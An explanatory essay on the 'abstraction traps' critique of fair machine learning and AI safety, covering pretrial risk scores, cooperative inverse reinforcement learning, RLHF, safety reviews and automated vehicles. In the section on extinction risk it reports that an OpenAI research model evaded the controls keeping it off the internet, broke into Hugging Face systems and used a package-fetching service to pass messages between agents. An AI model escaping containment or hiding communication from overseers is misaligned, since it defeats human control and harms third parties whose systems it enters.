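# The "Abstraction Traps" Critique of Technical Approaches to AI Risk

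## Pretrial risk scores and the five abstraction traps

Researchers fall into an abstraction trap when their technical model of a social problem leaves out some part of the social setting that affects the outcome. The idea comes from research on fairness in machine learning. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2020) extended it to two more fields. One is AI safety, by which they mean research on keeping very capable future systems aligned with human values. The other is "human-in-the-loop autonomy", their name for robotics and control research that models the people around a machine.

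The paper has five authors. McKane Andrus was then at the Partnership on AI in San Francisco, and Sarah Dean and Nathan Lambert were in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. Thomas Krendl Gilbert was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, itself a safety research group, and Tom Zick was at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the November 2020 IEEE International Symposium on Technology and Society. Its main claim is that researchers in each field turned one social danger (extinction, inequality or accidents) into a technical problem without examining how they had done so. Andrus and colleagues consider avoiding the traps only a first step, and propose a new kind of graduate training to go further.

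In computing, to abstract is to describe a system only by chosen inputs, outputs and the rule that connects them. The "bounding box" is the line a researcher draws between what the model covers and what it omits. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, institutions and rules that make it work as it does. The term and most of the remedies below come from Science and Technology Studies (STS), the social-science field that studies how technology and society shape each other.

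The five traps come from *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi. They wrote as participants in fair machine learning, the research field that tries to measure and reduce unequal treatment by learned models. They called most individual papers in the field excellent on their own terms but objected to its general method. They argued that fairness is a property of a social or legal system, such as a criminal court, and that calling software fair by itself is a category error because it is only one part of that system. Their running example is the risk score that judges use when deciding whom to detain before trial.

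### How a score reaches a judge

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home to await trial, must post bail, or stays in jail. A pretrial risk tool estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence before trial. These tools are often very simple. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the one Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, a list of twelve yes-or-no questions with points attached. A defendant with a settled address and an income would score 13, the top of the "moderate" band, if they had another case pending (7 points), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and a missed court date in an earlier criminal case (2). An earlier felony conviction would add one point and move them into the "high" band. Judges were told only the band, and they still made the decision.

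### The judge outside the box

The *framing trap* is the failure to model the whole system over which a social criterion such as fairness is supposed to hold. Selbst and colleagues describe three frames, each wider than the last. In the algorithmic frame, a researcher takes the data and labels as given and asks how well the model predicts one from the other. In Kentucky, that means asking whether the points predict missed hearings. Fairness has no definition in this frame. In the data frame, the researcher also examines the inputs and outputs themselves, and can ask whether the questions about past convictions raise one group's scores. Most research on fair machine learning uses this frame. The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions that act on the output, which in a courtroom means the judge.

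A risk tool's designers may guarantee that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity will stay below some percentage. That guarantee holds for the court's decisions only if the judge follows the tool's recommendations.

In an invented example, a pretrial risk tool recommends detaining 300 of the 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. The judge follows the tool except that she releases 100 of the defendants it flagged in the first group. She therefore detains 20% of the first group and 30% of the second, but an audit of the tool's recommendations would still find no disparity.

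Kentucky is a real case with the same structure, except that its recommendation favored leniency. From June 2011 the state advised judges not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculated that if the recommendation alone had decided every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their scores were higher. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed for each judge responding differently to the policy, that difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the advice. Why they did so is unclear, since the pattern weakens when the analysis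 accounts for rural counties, and Albright's 2025 revision leaves the racial comparison out of its main results.

Judges do depart from the advice. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared bail decisions made with and without the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases without the assessment and about a quarter with it. Seeing the assessment did not make the decisions more accurate. These results establish the first half of the framing argument, that a model of the tool is a poor model of the court. Whether overrides also break a fairness guarantee depends on who benefits from them, and in this trial error rates did not shift for any racial group.

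The STS remedy for the framing trap is what the sociologist John Law calls heterogeneous engineering, which means considering a system's human and machine parts together when designing it. Selbst and colleagues would treat incentives, local decision-making habits and regulation as part of the system, though they do not mean that anyone can engineer a judge.

### Loans and jail

The *portability trap* is the mistake of reusing a tool built for one social setting in another where it misleads or does harm. Machine learning practitioners are prone to it because they sort problems by the type of task. Predicting whether a borrower will default and predicting whether a defendant will miss court are both yes-or-no classification, so the same code handles both. Some researchers have gone further and built a "fair wrapper" meant to be added to any classifier.

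Andrus and colleagues compare lending with pretrial detention, which resemble each other in more than their code. As McKay points out, an employee or a judge often makes the final decision in both settings, and mistakes become visible only when a loan is granted or a defendant is released. A refused borrower has no chance to repay, and a jailed defendant has no chance to show up for court. But the mistakes do different kinds of harm. Someone wrongly refused a loan may be able to try another lender. Someone wrongly detained sits in jail without a conviction, may lose a job, and becomes more likely to plead guilty. If a bank chose a fairness rule with wrongly refused loans in mind, that choice does not justify using the rule for pretrial detention.

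Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, make the point more sharply with hiring. Suppose a module equalises false positive rates between two groups. In hiring, a false positive is an unsuitable person who gets the job. In predicting reoffending, it is someone who would not reoffend but whom the court may keep in jail. The same formula therefore equalises undeserved benefits in hiring and undeserved punishment in court.

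Moving a risk score from one court to another can also cause problems, because local concerns about fairness vary. Statisticians have methods for adapting a model to new data, but these treat a change of setting only as a change in the distribution of features and labels, which Selbst and colleagues consider far too limited. They draw instead on the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people there paid for electricity. Every design contains assumptions about its use, which Akrich called a "script". Selbst and colleagues recommend that researchers write down the script and its limits, and expect it to fail when the code is used in a new setting.

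### Which fairness?

The *formalism trap* is the failure to account for the full meaning of a social concept like fairness, which mathematics cannot settle. The standard example is the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, answered that the scores were equally accurate across groups. Carey and Wu (2022) explain in *The Fairness Field Guide* that both sides could be right because their definitions of fairness conflict.

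A second invented example shows the conflict. Again there are two groups of 1,000. In the first, 500 people would miss court if released; in the second, 200 would. In both groups the tool catches 60% of the people who would miss court, and in both groups 60% of those it flags really would miss it. By these two measures it treats the groups alike. In the first group, however, it flags 500 people, including 200 who would have turned up. That is 40% of the 500 reliable defendants. In the second it flags 200, including 80 who would have turned up, or 10% of the 800 reliable ones. The general relation is:

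false positive rate = c × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

A tool may catch the same share of true cases in two groups, and its flags may be correct equally often in both. If true cases are more common in one group, the tool's false positive rates must then differ between the groups. This conflict is avoided only if true cases are equally common in both groups or the tool makes no errors, and neither condition holds in courts.

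Mathematics can prove that the definitions conflict, but choosing which to keep requires someone to decide whose mistakes matter more. Setting the cut-off between risk bands also requires a value judgment, because the same predictions are consistent with different cut-offs. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, calls the cut-off a normative matter rather than an empirical one. Kentucky's legislature, for example, recommended lenient bail for every score below 14, which covered 90% of cases, while judges had been granting it in 32%. According to Albright, a cut-off at 4 would have matched existing practice.

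Selbst and colleagues also make the stronger claim that perhaps no formula can validly describe fairness. Their best argument is that fairness depends partly on procedure. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The outcome is identical, so a measure based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases. They add that people disagree about what is fair and change their minds, while code fixes one answer. They seem right about the concept of fairness, but their argument is less damaging to the practice of measuring it, because unequal error rates can be a useful warning sign without being a definition of fairness.

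The STS remedy allows for this by treating each formula as one group's answer to one problem and examining which groups had a say before everyone agreed to treat the matter as settled. For a pretrial score, "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" suggests combining an interpretable model with a formal procedure that lets a defence lawyer contest the result.

### After the tool arrives

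A designer falls into the *ripple effect trap* by overlooking how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the system around it. Judges might defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company made it, and their habits might change over the years. Evidence since 2019 gives little support to the worry that judges will defer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, that judges often override them, and that nothing so far suggests over-reliance. In one study they cite, the recommendations' influence fell over time.

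Kentucky's experience suggests a less obvious ripple effect. The scoring method did not change in June 2011, and only the recommendation was new. Yet lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. Some judges may have ignored the scores until the law made them part of bail discussions. After allowing for that, Albright attributes a 30 to 40% rise in lenient bail for defendants near the cut-off to the recommendation itself. The proposed explanation is that the recommendation gives judges political cover, because the legislature shares the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit that account but contain no direct evidence of motive. A designer who thought of the tool only as a source of information would have predicted no change.

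A risk score can also change which values guide a decision. At sentencing, a court weighs several purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A score measures dangerousness, which may then crowd out the other purposes. People also change their behavior in response to measurement. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested, which gives defendants a reason to lie, and a model that assumes honest answers will then make poor predictions. STS researchers have documented such patterns many times, along with the tendency of powerful groups to use new technology to strengthen their position. The remedy is to look for these patterns in advance, run pilot studies, and ask "what if" questions, such as what would happen if a county adopted a score to release more people and then elected a government that used it to jail them.

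### Whether to build

The *solutionism trap* is the failure to recognise that the best answer to a problem may involve no technology. A researcher who starts from a tool and keeps expanding the model never asks whether the tool should exist. Selbst and colleagues argue that expanding the model doesn't help when people still disagree about what fairness requires, or when the system is too complex to model. The STS remedy is to accept "do not design this" as a respectable research result. For pretrial detention, one alternative to the score is to presume release for everyone charged with a non-violent offence.

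"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" probably goes too far in saying that when information is lacking, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. Human judges already make approximations under the status quo. One simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review found that an algorithm choosing whom to release could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. But the simulation removed judges from the decision, and the tool brought no gain in Wisconsin, where judges were still involved. The comparison is loose because the two studies concern different tools in different places, but one would expect this kind of shortfall from the framing trap.

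Selbst and colleagues recommend going through the traps in reverse, and Andrus and colleagues adopt the same order for all three of their fields:

1. Is a technical tool appropriate here at all, compared with current practice and with other policies?
2. Can its designers predict how it will change the setting, so that the problem they set out to solve is still the problem once the tool is in use?
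3. Can it handle fairness as something procedural, dependent on context and open to dispute?
4. Does the model fit this court, as opposed to the one it came from?
5. Does the frame include the data and the people on whom the fairness claim depends?

Whether to build a tool comes first in the order because it is easiest to decide against one before anyone has code to defend. Sometimes researchers don't get to make that decision. Pennsylvania law, for example, requires a risk tool for sentencing, so researchers there start with the second question.

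### Every model leaves something out

One objection to the critique is that every model omits most of the world, which is why models are useful. If leaving out social context is an error, then all modelling is an error, and the list of traps gives no guidance.

Neither group of authors opposes abstraction. Selbst and colleagues call it essential to computer science and say that modeling the entire network around a tool would lose the benefits of abstraction. Andrus and colleagues write that technical work "will always rely on abstraction and framing". In the 2019 paper, Selbst and colleagues advise setting the boundary of an abstraction to include at least one technical element and one social element, such as an institution, a regulation or a possible human action. They say this gives better results and keeps the problem tractable.

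This answers the objection, because the complaint is about particular omissions, not modelling itself. It gives little guidance on where to stop, though, since it sets a minimum and no maximum. It also doesn't help anyone choose which social element to include, and that choice can decide the result. A careful team in Kentucky in 2011 could have met the standard by modelling the points table together with a typical judge. It would still have missed most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect, because that difference lay in how judges varied from one another. The standard doesn't indicate whether the team should also have included the counties, the prosecutors or the next election.

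Selbst and colleagues ask researchers, in passing, to say which parts of the system they considered when testing for fairness and to identify the exact decision to which the criterion applies. Together, these requests suggest a better rule, though Selbst and colleagues never state it, that the analysis should cover every part of the system the claim depends on. A developer who says "this tool flags both groups at the same rate" can stop at the data frame, but one who says "this court will detain both groups at the same rate" has to include the judges and the differences among them, or make only the smaller claim.

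Even then, nobody knows in advance which omission will matter. Albright needed about 142,000 bail cases, most of them decided after the policy began, to find that variation between judges mattered.

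## Value alignment and the criticism of AI safety

Andrus and colleagues apply the five traps to three research fields that have little contact with one another. Each field began in response to a different danger and developed its own tools to address it.

| Field | Danger | Technical response | Time-scale | Level of abstraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | Extinction | Forecasting and value alignment | Long term | Highest; machine learning is a tool, and robotics an application of formal guarantees |
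| Fair machine learning | Inequality | Fairness criteria and accountability | Present; individual models with imperfect data | Close to social settings and their history |
| Human-in-the-loop autonomy | Accidents | Controllability and reachability | Both; safety in bad road conditions now, and later changes in how people interact | Close to physical machines and bodies |

Value alignment means making an AI system's objective match what the relevant people want. Controllability concerns whether an operator can steer a system into a chosen state, and reachability concerns which states the system could get into, such as a collision.

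Andrus and colleagues see all three fields as attempts to escape the framing trap by adding to the model what an older field left out. Safety researchers question the objective that engineers give a machine, fairness researchers look at the inequalities that optimisation produces, and autonomy researchers model the people near the robot. But to put people into a model, a researcher has to describe them in the model's terms, perhaps as a source of reward, members of a group or a disturbance to a vehicle's path. That description already assumes what the danger is and whose view of it counts. Because the model now includes people, the social question looks settled, but the researcher has only put it off. Andrus and colleagues call this deferral, and write that it "often takes the form of skillfully avoiding" the traps.

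Deferring a question does no harm if somebody suitable takes it up later. A structural engineer, for example, doesn't decide whether a town needs a bridge. The paper's best example of a harmful deferral is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets companies process personal data with consent but left the consent requirement badly underspecified. According to Andrus and colleagues, powerful companies filled the gap with their own standards, which won enough acceptance in the market to take hold before the law could catch up.

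### The charges against AI safety

In 2020 AI safety was a young community without its own conference. Andrus and colleagues describe its members as people who feared that AI would soon grow beyond its makers' control. The paper gives some credit to forecasting, the field's work on estimating when AI will reach particular capabilities. It cites a survey of AI experts about when machines would outperform people as an example of researchers examining the field's assumptions.

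Andrus and colleagues criticize value alignment more harshly. They write that much of the rigorous work in this area relies on intuitions from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested people produce a desired result. A mechanism designer starts from an objective and usually assumes that participants are perfectly rational. Andrus and colleagues say that such assumptions bring with them the limits of social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. They don't explain which limits they mean or which results are affected.

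They also say that AI safety considers ripple effects only "in a narrowly formal manner". In their example, engineers add the effects of automated vehicles on traffic and roads to their models without asking whether such vehicles should dominate future transport. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is probably the work on arms races between AI developers, which the paper cites elsewhere. A race model can show how one team's progress makes another less careful, but it would usually leave out how a race changes the politics and values of the countries involved, which is closer to what STS researchers mean by a ripple effect.

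### One human and one robot

Andrus and colleagues cite cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as their example of a formalism. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal definition of the value alignment problem.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward someone seems to be pursuing from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using it for alignment. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of a person making coffee would try to get coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they never show where the spare supplies are or what to do if the pot stays on the heat.

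Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe a game between a human and a robot that receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter, θ. Only the human sees θ at the start, though both know how likely each value is. They act and watch each other, and the robot updates its belief about θ from what the human does. Because they share a reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so nobody has to program either behaviour separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the pair can do as well as possible with strategies that depend only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ.

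In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human can make two items, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot assumes it is watching an expert, it can conclude only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate becomes 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. A model of a person who simply pursues her own goal would leave out this benefit of teaching the robot.

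### Tea for two

An invented example shows where the game stops being enough. A robot puts the chance that Ana wants tea at 0.7 and the chance that she wants coffee at 0.3. The right drink scores +1 and the wrong one −1. Serving tea at once is worth

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

If the robot asks first, it always serves the right drink. The penalty for bothering her is 0.2, so asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The robot should ask, and asking would still be better with any penalty below 0.6.

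Now Ben joins Ana. He wants whichever drink she doesn't, and the robot can make only one pot. Either drink pleases one person and disappoints the other, for a total of 0. Asking no longer helps, because even if the robot learned who wants what, the total would still be 0, or −0.2 after the penalty for asking. If a designer gives Ana's score a weight of w and Ben's a weight of 1 − w, Ana's drink is worth 2w − 1, so the choice depends only on whether w is above or below one half. The robot can't find w by watching Ana and Ben, because w is a decision about how to treat them and has to come from outside the game.

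This is a reconstruction, and Andrus and colleagues do not work out such a case. They write that researchers using this formalism take "a largely technical approach" borrowed from economic game theory. They add that students should learn to notice when its metaphors are confused, since the same game can function both as mechanism design and as an interface between a user and a robot. The drinks example shows why the confusion might matter, because an interface has to serve its user, while a mechanism for a group has to settle whose interests count.

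Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had seen the gap themselves and suggested an extension, "akin to mechanism design", in which the robot maximises collective utility for people with competing objectives. A defender of the approach can add any rule from social choice theory, such as summing scores, voting or taking turns. If a third person shares Ana's taste, summing and voting both produce Ana's drink every day, while taking turns gives Ben his drink one day in three. The formalism can handle the group once it has a rule. It may even make the choice easier to see, because a programmer has to write down w, which a committee can leave vague.

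But someone must still choose the rule, and any rule for choosing rules must itself be chosen. A cleverer formula can't avoid this choice either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. These problems are not faults in the game as a model of one user and one robot, but they arise when researchers move from that case to aligning a machine with "humanity as a whole", which Andrus and colleagues include in their description of value alignment.

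The charge about perfect rationality is weaker. Two years before the critique appeared, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a much faster way to solve these games that also relaxes the assumption of a rational human. The method still requires a human who knows θ, so it does not cover a person who hasn't yet decided what she wants or a public whose members disagree.

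### When there is no standard to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that in AI, misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry" between person and machine. Dobbe, Gilbert (who also co-wrote the 2020 paper) and Mintz reject that kind of assumption in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They distinguish normative uncertainty, in which a machine has yet to learn features of its environment that determine the best behaviour, from normative indeterminacy, in which people have no agreed standard for it to learn. Observing more behaviour can reduce the machine's uncertainty but can't create a standard that people haven't agreed on.

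Dobbe and colleagues explain the difference with an old puzzle about a heap of sand. If someone removes the grains one by one, at some point the heap is no longer a heap. Philosophers known as epistemicists believe that the removal of one particular grain ends the heap, even if nobody can tell which. Dobbe and colleagues think value alignment rests on a similar assumption about safety, that the right boundary exists and preference data would reveal it. They cite three principles from computer scientist Stuart Russell: a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, should begin uncertain about them, and should treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence of what they are.

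Other philosophers hold that nothing in the world favours one definition of a heap over another. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with critics who refuse certain systems outright, such as facial recognition. They connect the fairness literature with the view that a word means whatever a community agrees it means. They find all of these responses incomplete. People's behaviour may be hard to observe, or observing it may require unacceptable surveillance. Refusing one system doesn't produce a better one. And fairness metrics again defer the remaining disagreements to designers or the public.

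Dobbe and colleagues take the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, two options matter about equally but differ in kind, and neither is better. For example, a developer may have to choose between a more accurate model and a simpler one whose decisions people can question. A formula can trade accuracy against accountability only after somebody has decided how much weight to give each. Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to be able to object when developers decide what a system is for, what it represents, how to optimise and test it, and how to put it into use. If the objections persist, not building the system should remain an option. They argue that developers must settle in advance any disagreement that would stop the system from working, and leave the others to the people affected. This improves on the 2020 argument because it distinguishes acceptable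 deferral from harmful deferral by who is left to decide the question.

The argument works against the idea that preference data can settle every question about safety, but it doesn't show that deliberation can. Dobbe and colleagues admit that including enough perspectives can conflict with reaching a decision, and somebody has to resolve that conflict too. Their argument also has less force for harms that everyone rejects. Although "safe" is vague in borderline cases, human extinction is clearly unsafe.

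### How likely is extinction?

Andrus and colleagues set aside the question of how likely extinction is. They write that AI safety arose to confront extinction "regardless of the likelihood of such a scenario", and that all three fields justify their tools by "historically-sedimented perceptions of risk". But knowing where a fear came from is not enough to judge whether it is mistaken. Aviation engineers, for example, worry about crashes because of a long history of crashes, and that history is no reason to doubt the danger.

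Andrus and colleagues never say that the fear of extinction is mistaken. They treat it in the same way as inequality and accidents, which nobody thinks are imaginary. Still, leaving out likelihood weakens the procedure they recommend. Its first question is whether a technical solution is worth designing, and the answer depends partly on how probable and how bad the danger is. A narrow technical programme might deserve priority despite everything it omits if extinction within a few decades is a serious possibility, but it is a poor use of effort if the chance is negligible.

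If people join a field because they already fear an outcome, their agreement about its probability is weaker evidence than it looks. Andrus and colleagues could have used the field's history to make this argument, but they would have had to discuss the probability estimates.

Loss of control has also become less hypothetical since 2020. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model evaded the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, cited the incident as a sign of growing risk. The incident shows that a developer can lose control of a model in practice, as AI safety researchers had feared, though it was very far from an extinction event and doesn't establish how likely one is.

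The details don't fit the abstraction critique neatly either. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that the model reached the internet through an internal service for fetching software packages. It also used the service to pass messages between agents that should have had no contact. The engineers' understanding of the system was incomplete, but they had overlooked a way to use a piece of software, which involved no institution or social practice.

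### Learning from human feedback

The 2020 paper does not discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies have since used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Three of its authors, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, later criticised the assumptions behind the method in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023).

People first compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give the chosen answers higher scores, by minimising

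log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

where each r is an answer's score. (Lambert and colleagues print the two scores the other way round, which would favour the rejected answer.) Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score well.

Ana and Ben's problem also arises on a larger scale. Suppose, in another invented case, that 60 people in 100 prefer a blunt answer and 40 prefer a gentle one. A well-fitted reward model scores the blunt answer about 0.41 higher, a small gap that still reflects how divided people were. But a chatbot that only maximises its score will give everyone the blunt answer. The minority loses its influence at the optimisation step, which imposes a majority rule that perhaps nobody chose.

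Lambert and colleagues separate the assumptions that researchers state from the "presumptions" that they adopt in practice. One presumption is that choices between two options can serve as a basis for human values. Another is that a single model can represent many users by aggregating their preferences. They trace the problem to control engineering, where a designer can define success exactly, for example as using the least energy. Preferences offer no such fixed target, because they change over time and with how a screen displays the options, and they may shift while a worker labels one example after another.

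Earlier studies found that reward models agreed with people only about 60 to 75% of the time. Lambert and colleagues ask whether developers should treat disagreement among labellers as noise or as information. Careless labelling and real conflicts of value would both lower the agreement rate, so developers can't answer the question from that rate. It is also unclear whose preferences the labels express. Companies give labellers detailed instructions, so the data may reflect the instructions, the labellers' own values or both.

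Lambert and colleagues also quote a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others, who called their approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as it received enough feedback. This clearly defers the ethical questions. Lambert and colleagues answer that whoever builds the application must then specify its ethics and say whose preferences count and by how much. They recommend testing reward models directly, telling users which preferences a model is meant to follow, and documenting changes in Reward Reports, a kind of running record for learning systems. Their case is mostly historical and conceptual. They run no experiments and rely on other researchers for the claim that averaging suppresses the views of underrepresented groups.

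### Safety reviews in 2026

The line between the fields has blurred since 2020. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists both inequality from biased outputs and cyberattacks among the safety risks of the most advanced models. Safety work at the large laboratories is also less abstract than the 2020 description suggests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers model alignment, isolated computing environments, safeguards that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞, the company says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use and from there to the public. This process is much closer to the heterogeneous engineering that STS scholars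 recommend than to a two-player game.

OpenAI also wants a "safety case" before any frontier training run continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". It calls them an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation. The Chinese journalist 卜淑情 explains the proposed procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague who did not work on the training team's write-up looks for flaws in the argument and describes them in a dissent report, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders in research and safety and to the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

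Dobbe and colleagues asked for ways to dissent, and this procedure provides one. But they wanted them for everyone a system affects, and here the people who write the dissent report and hold the vetoes all work for OpenAI. Third parties do test the most capable models before release, and the company says it will publish its findings after serious incidents.

Legislators now set some requirements. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. For the most serious risks, though, OpenAI still uses the definitions in its own Preparedness Framework.

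## Automated vehicles and the documentation of learning systems

Researchers in human-in-the-loop autonomy take much of their method from control engineering and aerospace. Engineers in those fields prove that a machine will stay within safe limits and add backup components in case it doesn't. Andrus and colleagues give the example of an automated car changing lanes.

The car's planner predicts what nearby drivers will probably do and picks a fairly aggressive manoeuvre on that basis. As a backup, a reachability check computes every situation that could follow if the other drivers did anything within certain assumed limits, so that the car can avoid those that lead to a crash. If a driver does something the planner didn't expect, the car drops the plan and relies on the reachability check instead.

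Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second and wants to pull in 20 metres ahead of a driver doing 30. (The figures are made up.) The car can accelerate at 2 m/s². The planner expects the driver to ease off at 1 m/s², and then the gap never falls below about 16 metres. But if she accelerates at 2 m/s² as well, she goes on closing at 5 metres per second and reaches the car in 4 seconds. Returning to the old lane takes 2 seconds, so the car may continue only while

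gap > 2 × closing speed

The gap reaches that 10-metre limit after 2 seconds. The car then turns back and is out of the way just as she arrives.

This guarantee holds only if drivers stay within the assumed limits. A driver who accelerates at 4 m/s² would trigger the check after 1 second, with a gap of 14 metres and a closing speed of 7 metres per second. In the next 2 seconds she would gain 18 metres and hit the car. Engineers can widen the limits, but the car drives more cautiously each time they do, and one that allowed for everything a driver might do would never change lanes.

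Within the limits, the check protects people even when the planner's predictions are wrong. It doesn't make the car's behavior easy for others to predict, and Andrus and colleagues suggest that people may judge reliability more by predictability than by formal proof. The planner may also take traffic into account and order a lane change only if it helps the general flow. That still doesn't account for the extra driving people do once driving is easier, which could fill a city's streets even if every car passed the check. Nor does it address whether such cars should dominate transport.

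Andrus and colleagues present aerospace as a better model, because aircraft designers have to know about flight-deck procedures and air traffic control. The comparison supports a wider frame for engineers. But aircraft designers don't decide how much people should fly, and it would be just as odd to expect the design of a lane-change controller to settle the largest question, transport policy.

### Four questions for a research field

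Four of the 2020 paper's five authors proposed a way to compare fields in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021). They ask what a field's members value, how the field's models relate to the world they act on, how members agree about risk, and what members do about failure.

| Question | AI safety | Fair machine learning | Human-in-the-loop autonomy |
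| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | The system learns what people want | The system distributes benefits and harms by explicit criteria | People can control the system precisely |
| Optimisation | Choose the outcome, then design incentives that produce it | Classify cases in the world as it stands | Start from the physics and rule out the worst states |
| Consensus | Experts forecast | Several disciplines and affected people debate | Companies and regulators certify |
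| Failure | Prove in advance that the system is beneficial | Let people contest the system, or refuse it | Keep the system stable, with backups |

Dean and colleagues use a car to explain the second question. An AI safety researcher would model the whole roadway and then give all road users incentives to behave as the model requires. An autonomy researcher would take the laws of motion and normal following distances as fixed, and use reachability to prevent crashes. A fairness researcher might care less about reducing crashes than about recording where they happen and who is responsible.

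The first of these sketches is doubtful. Dean and colleagues cite no safety researcher who wants to run a road this way, and the alignment game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed starts from one person's preferences. The fairness researcher's answer doesn't itself make a car safe, though a company that expects to take the blame has a reason to build a safer one. Still, the comparison shows a real difference: someone who treats drivers' habits as fixed will adapt the car to them, while someone who treats them as adjustable may try to change the drivers. Adapting the car could mean making it behave submissively at a four-way stop so that people can tell what it will do.

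Dean and colleagues distinguish robustness, or how rarely a system fails, from resilience, or whether it fails safely. Autonomy engineers want both. They divide a vehicle into subsystems and try to show that each seldom fails and that several seldom fail together. If two sensors each fail on one trip in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on one trip in a million. But the failures may not be independent, since fog may blind both sensors at once. Dean and colleagues argue that in AI safety, the only recourse after a failure is to switch the system off.

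The longer example is the consumer drone. Autonomy researchers would guarantee that it doesn't hit anyone, and safety researchers would forecast what swarms of drones might do. Fairness researchers would look for biased data in its vision system, and might reject using drones for surveillance altogether. Fairness research is the only one of these approaches in which not building the technology is a normal result.

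### What a designer decides before learning starts

In 2022 the same four authors turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) argues that the main risks of such a system lie in how the designer set the task, whereas those of a model that only makes predictions lie in its outputs. For a traffic system, the designer decides what it can observe (the state, such as cars' positions and speeds), what it can do (its actions, such as braking), which number it should maximise (the reward) and how far ahead it plans (the horizon). The system then finds its own rule for choosing actions.

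The white paper links each design choice to a risk. An automated car with too short a horizon may brake hard just before every stop sign, while one with too long a horizon may crawl along to prepare for a jam miles ahead and anger the drivers behind it. Gilbert and colleagues call the risk here "inappropriate flow", because a longer horizon draws in information from parts of life that have their own rules about who may know what. Their braking example shows that the horizon matters, but it doesn't illustrate this risk.

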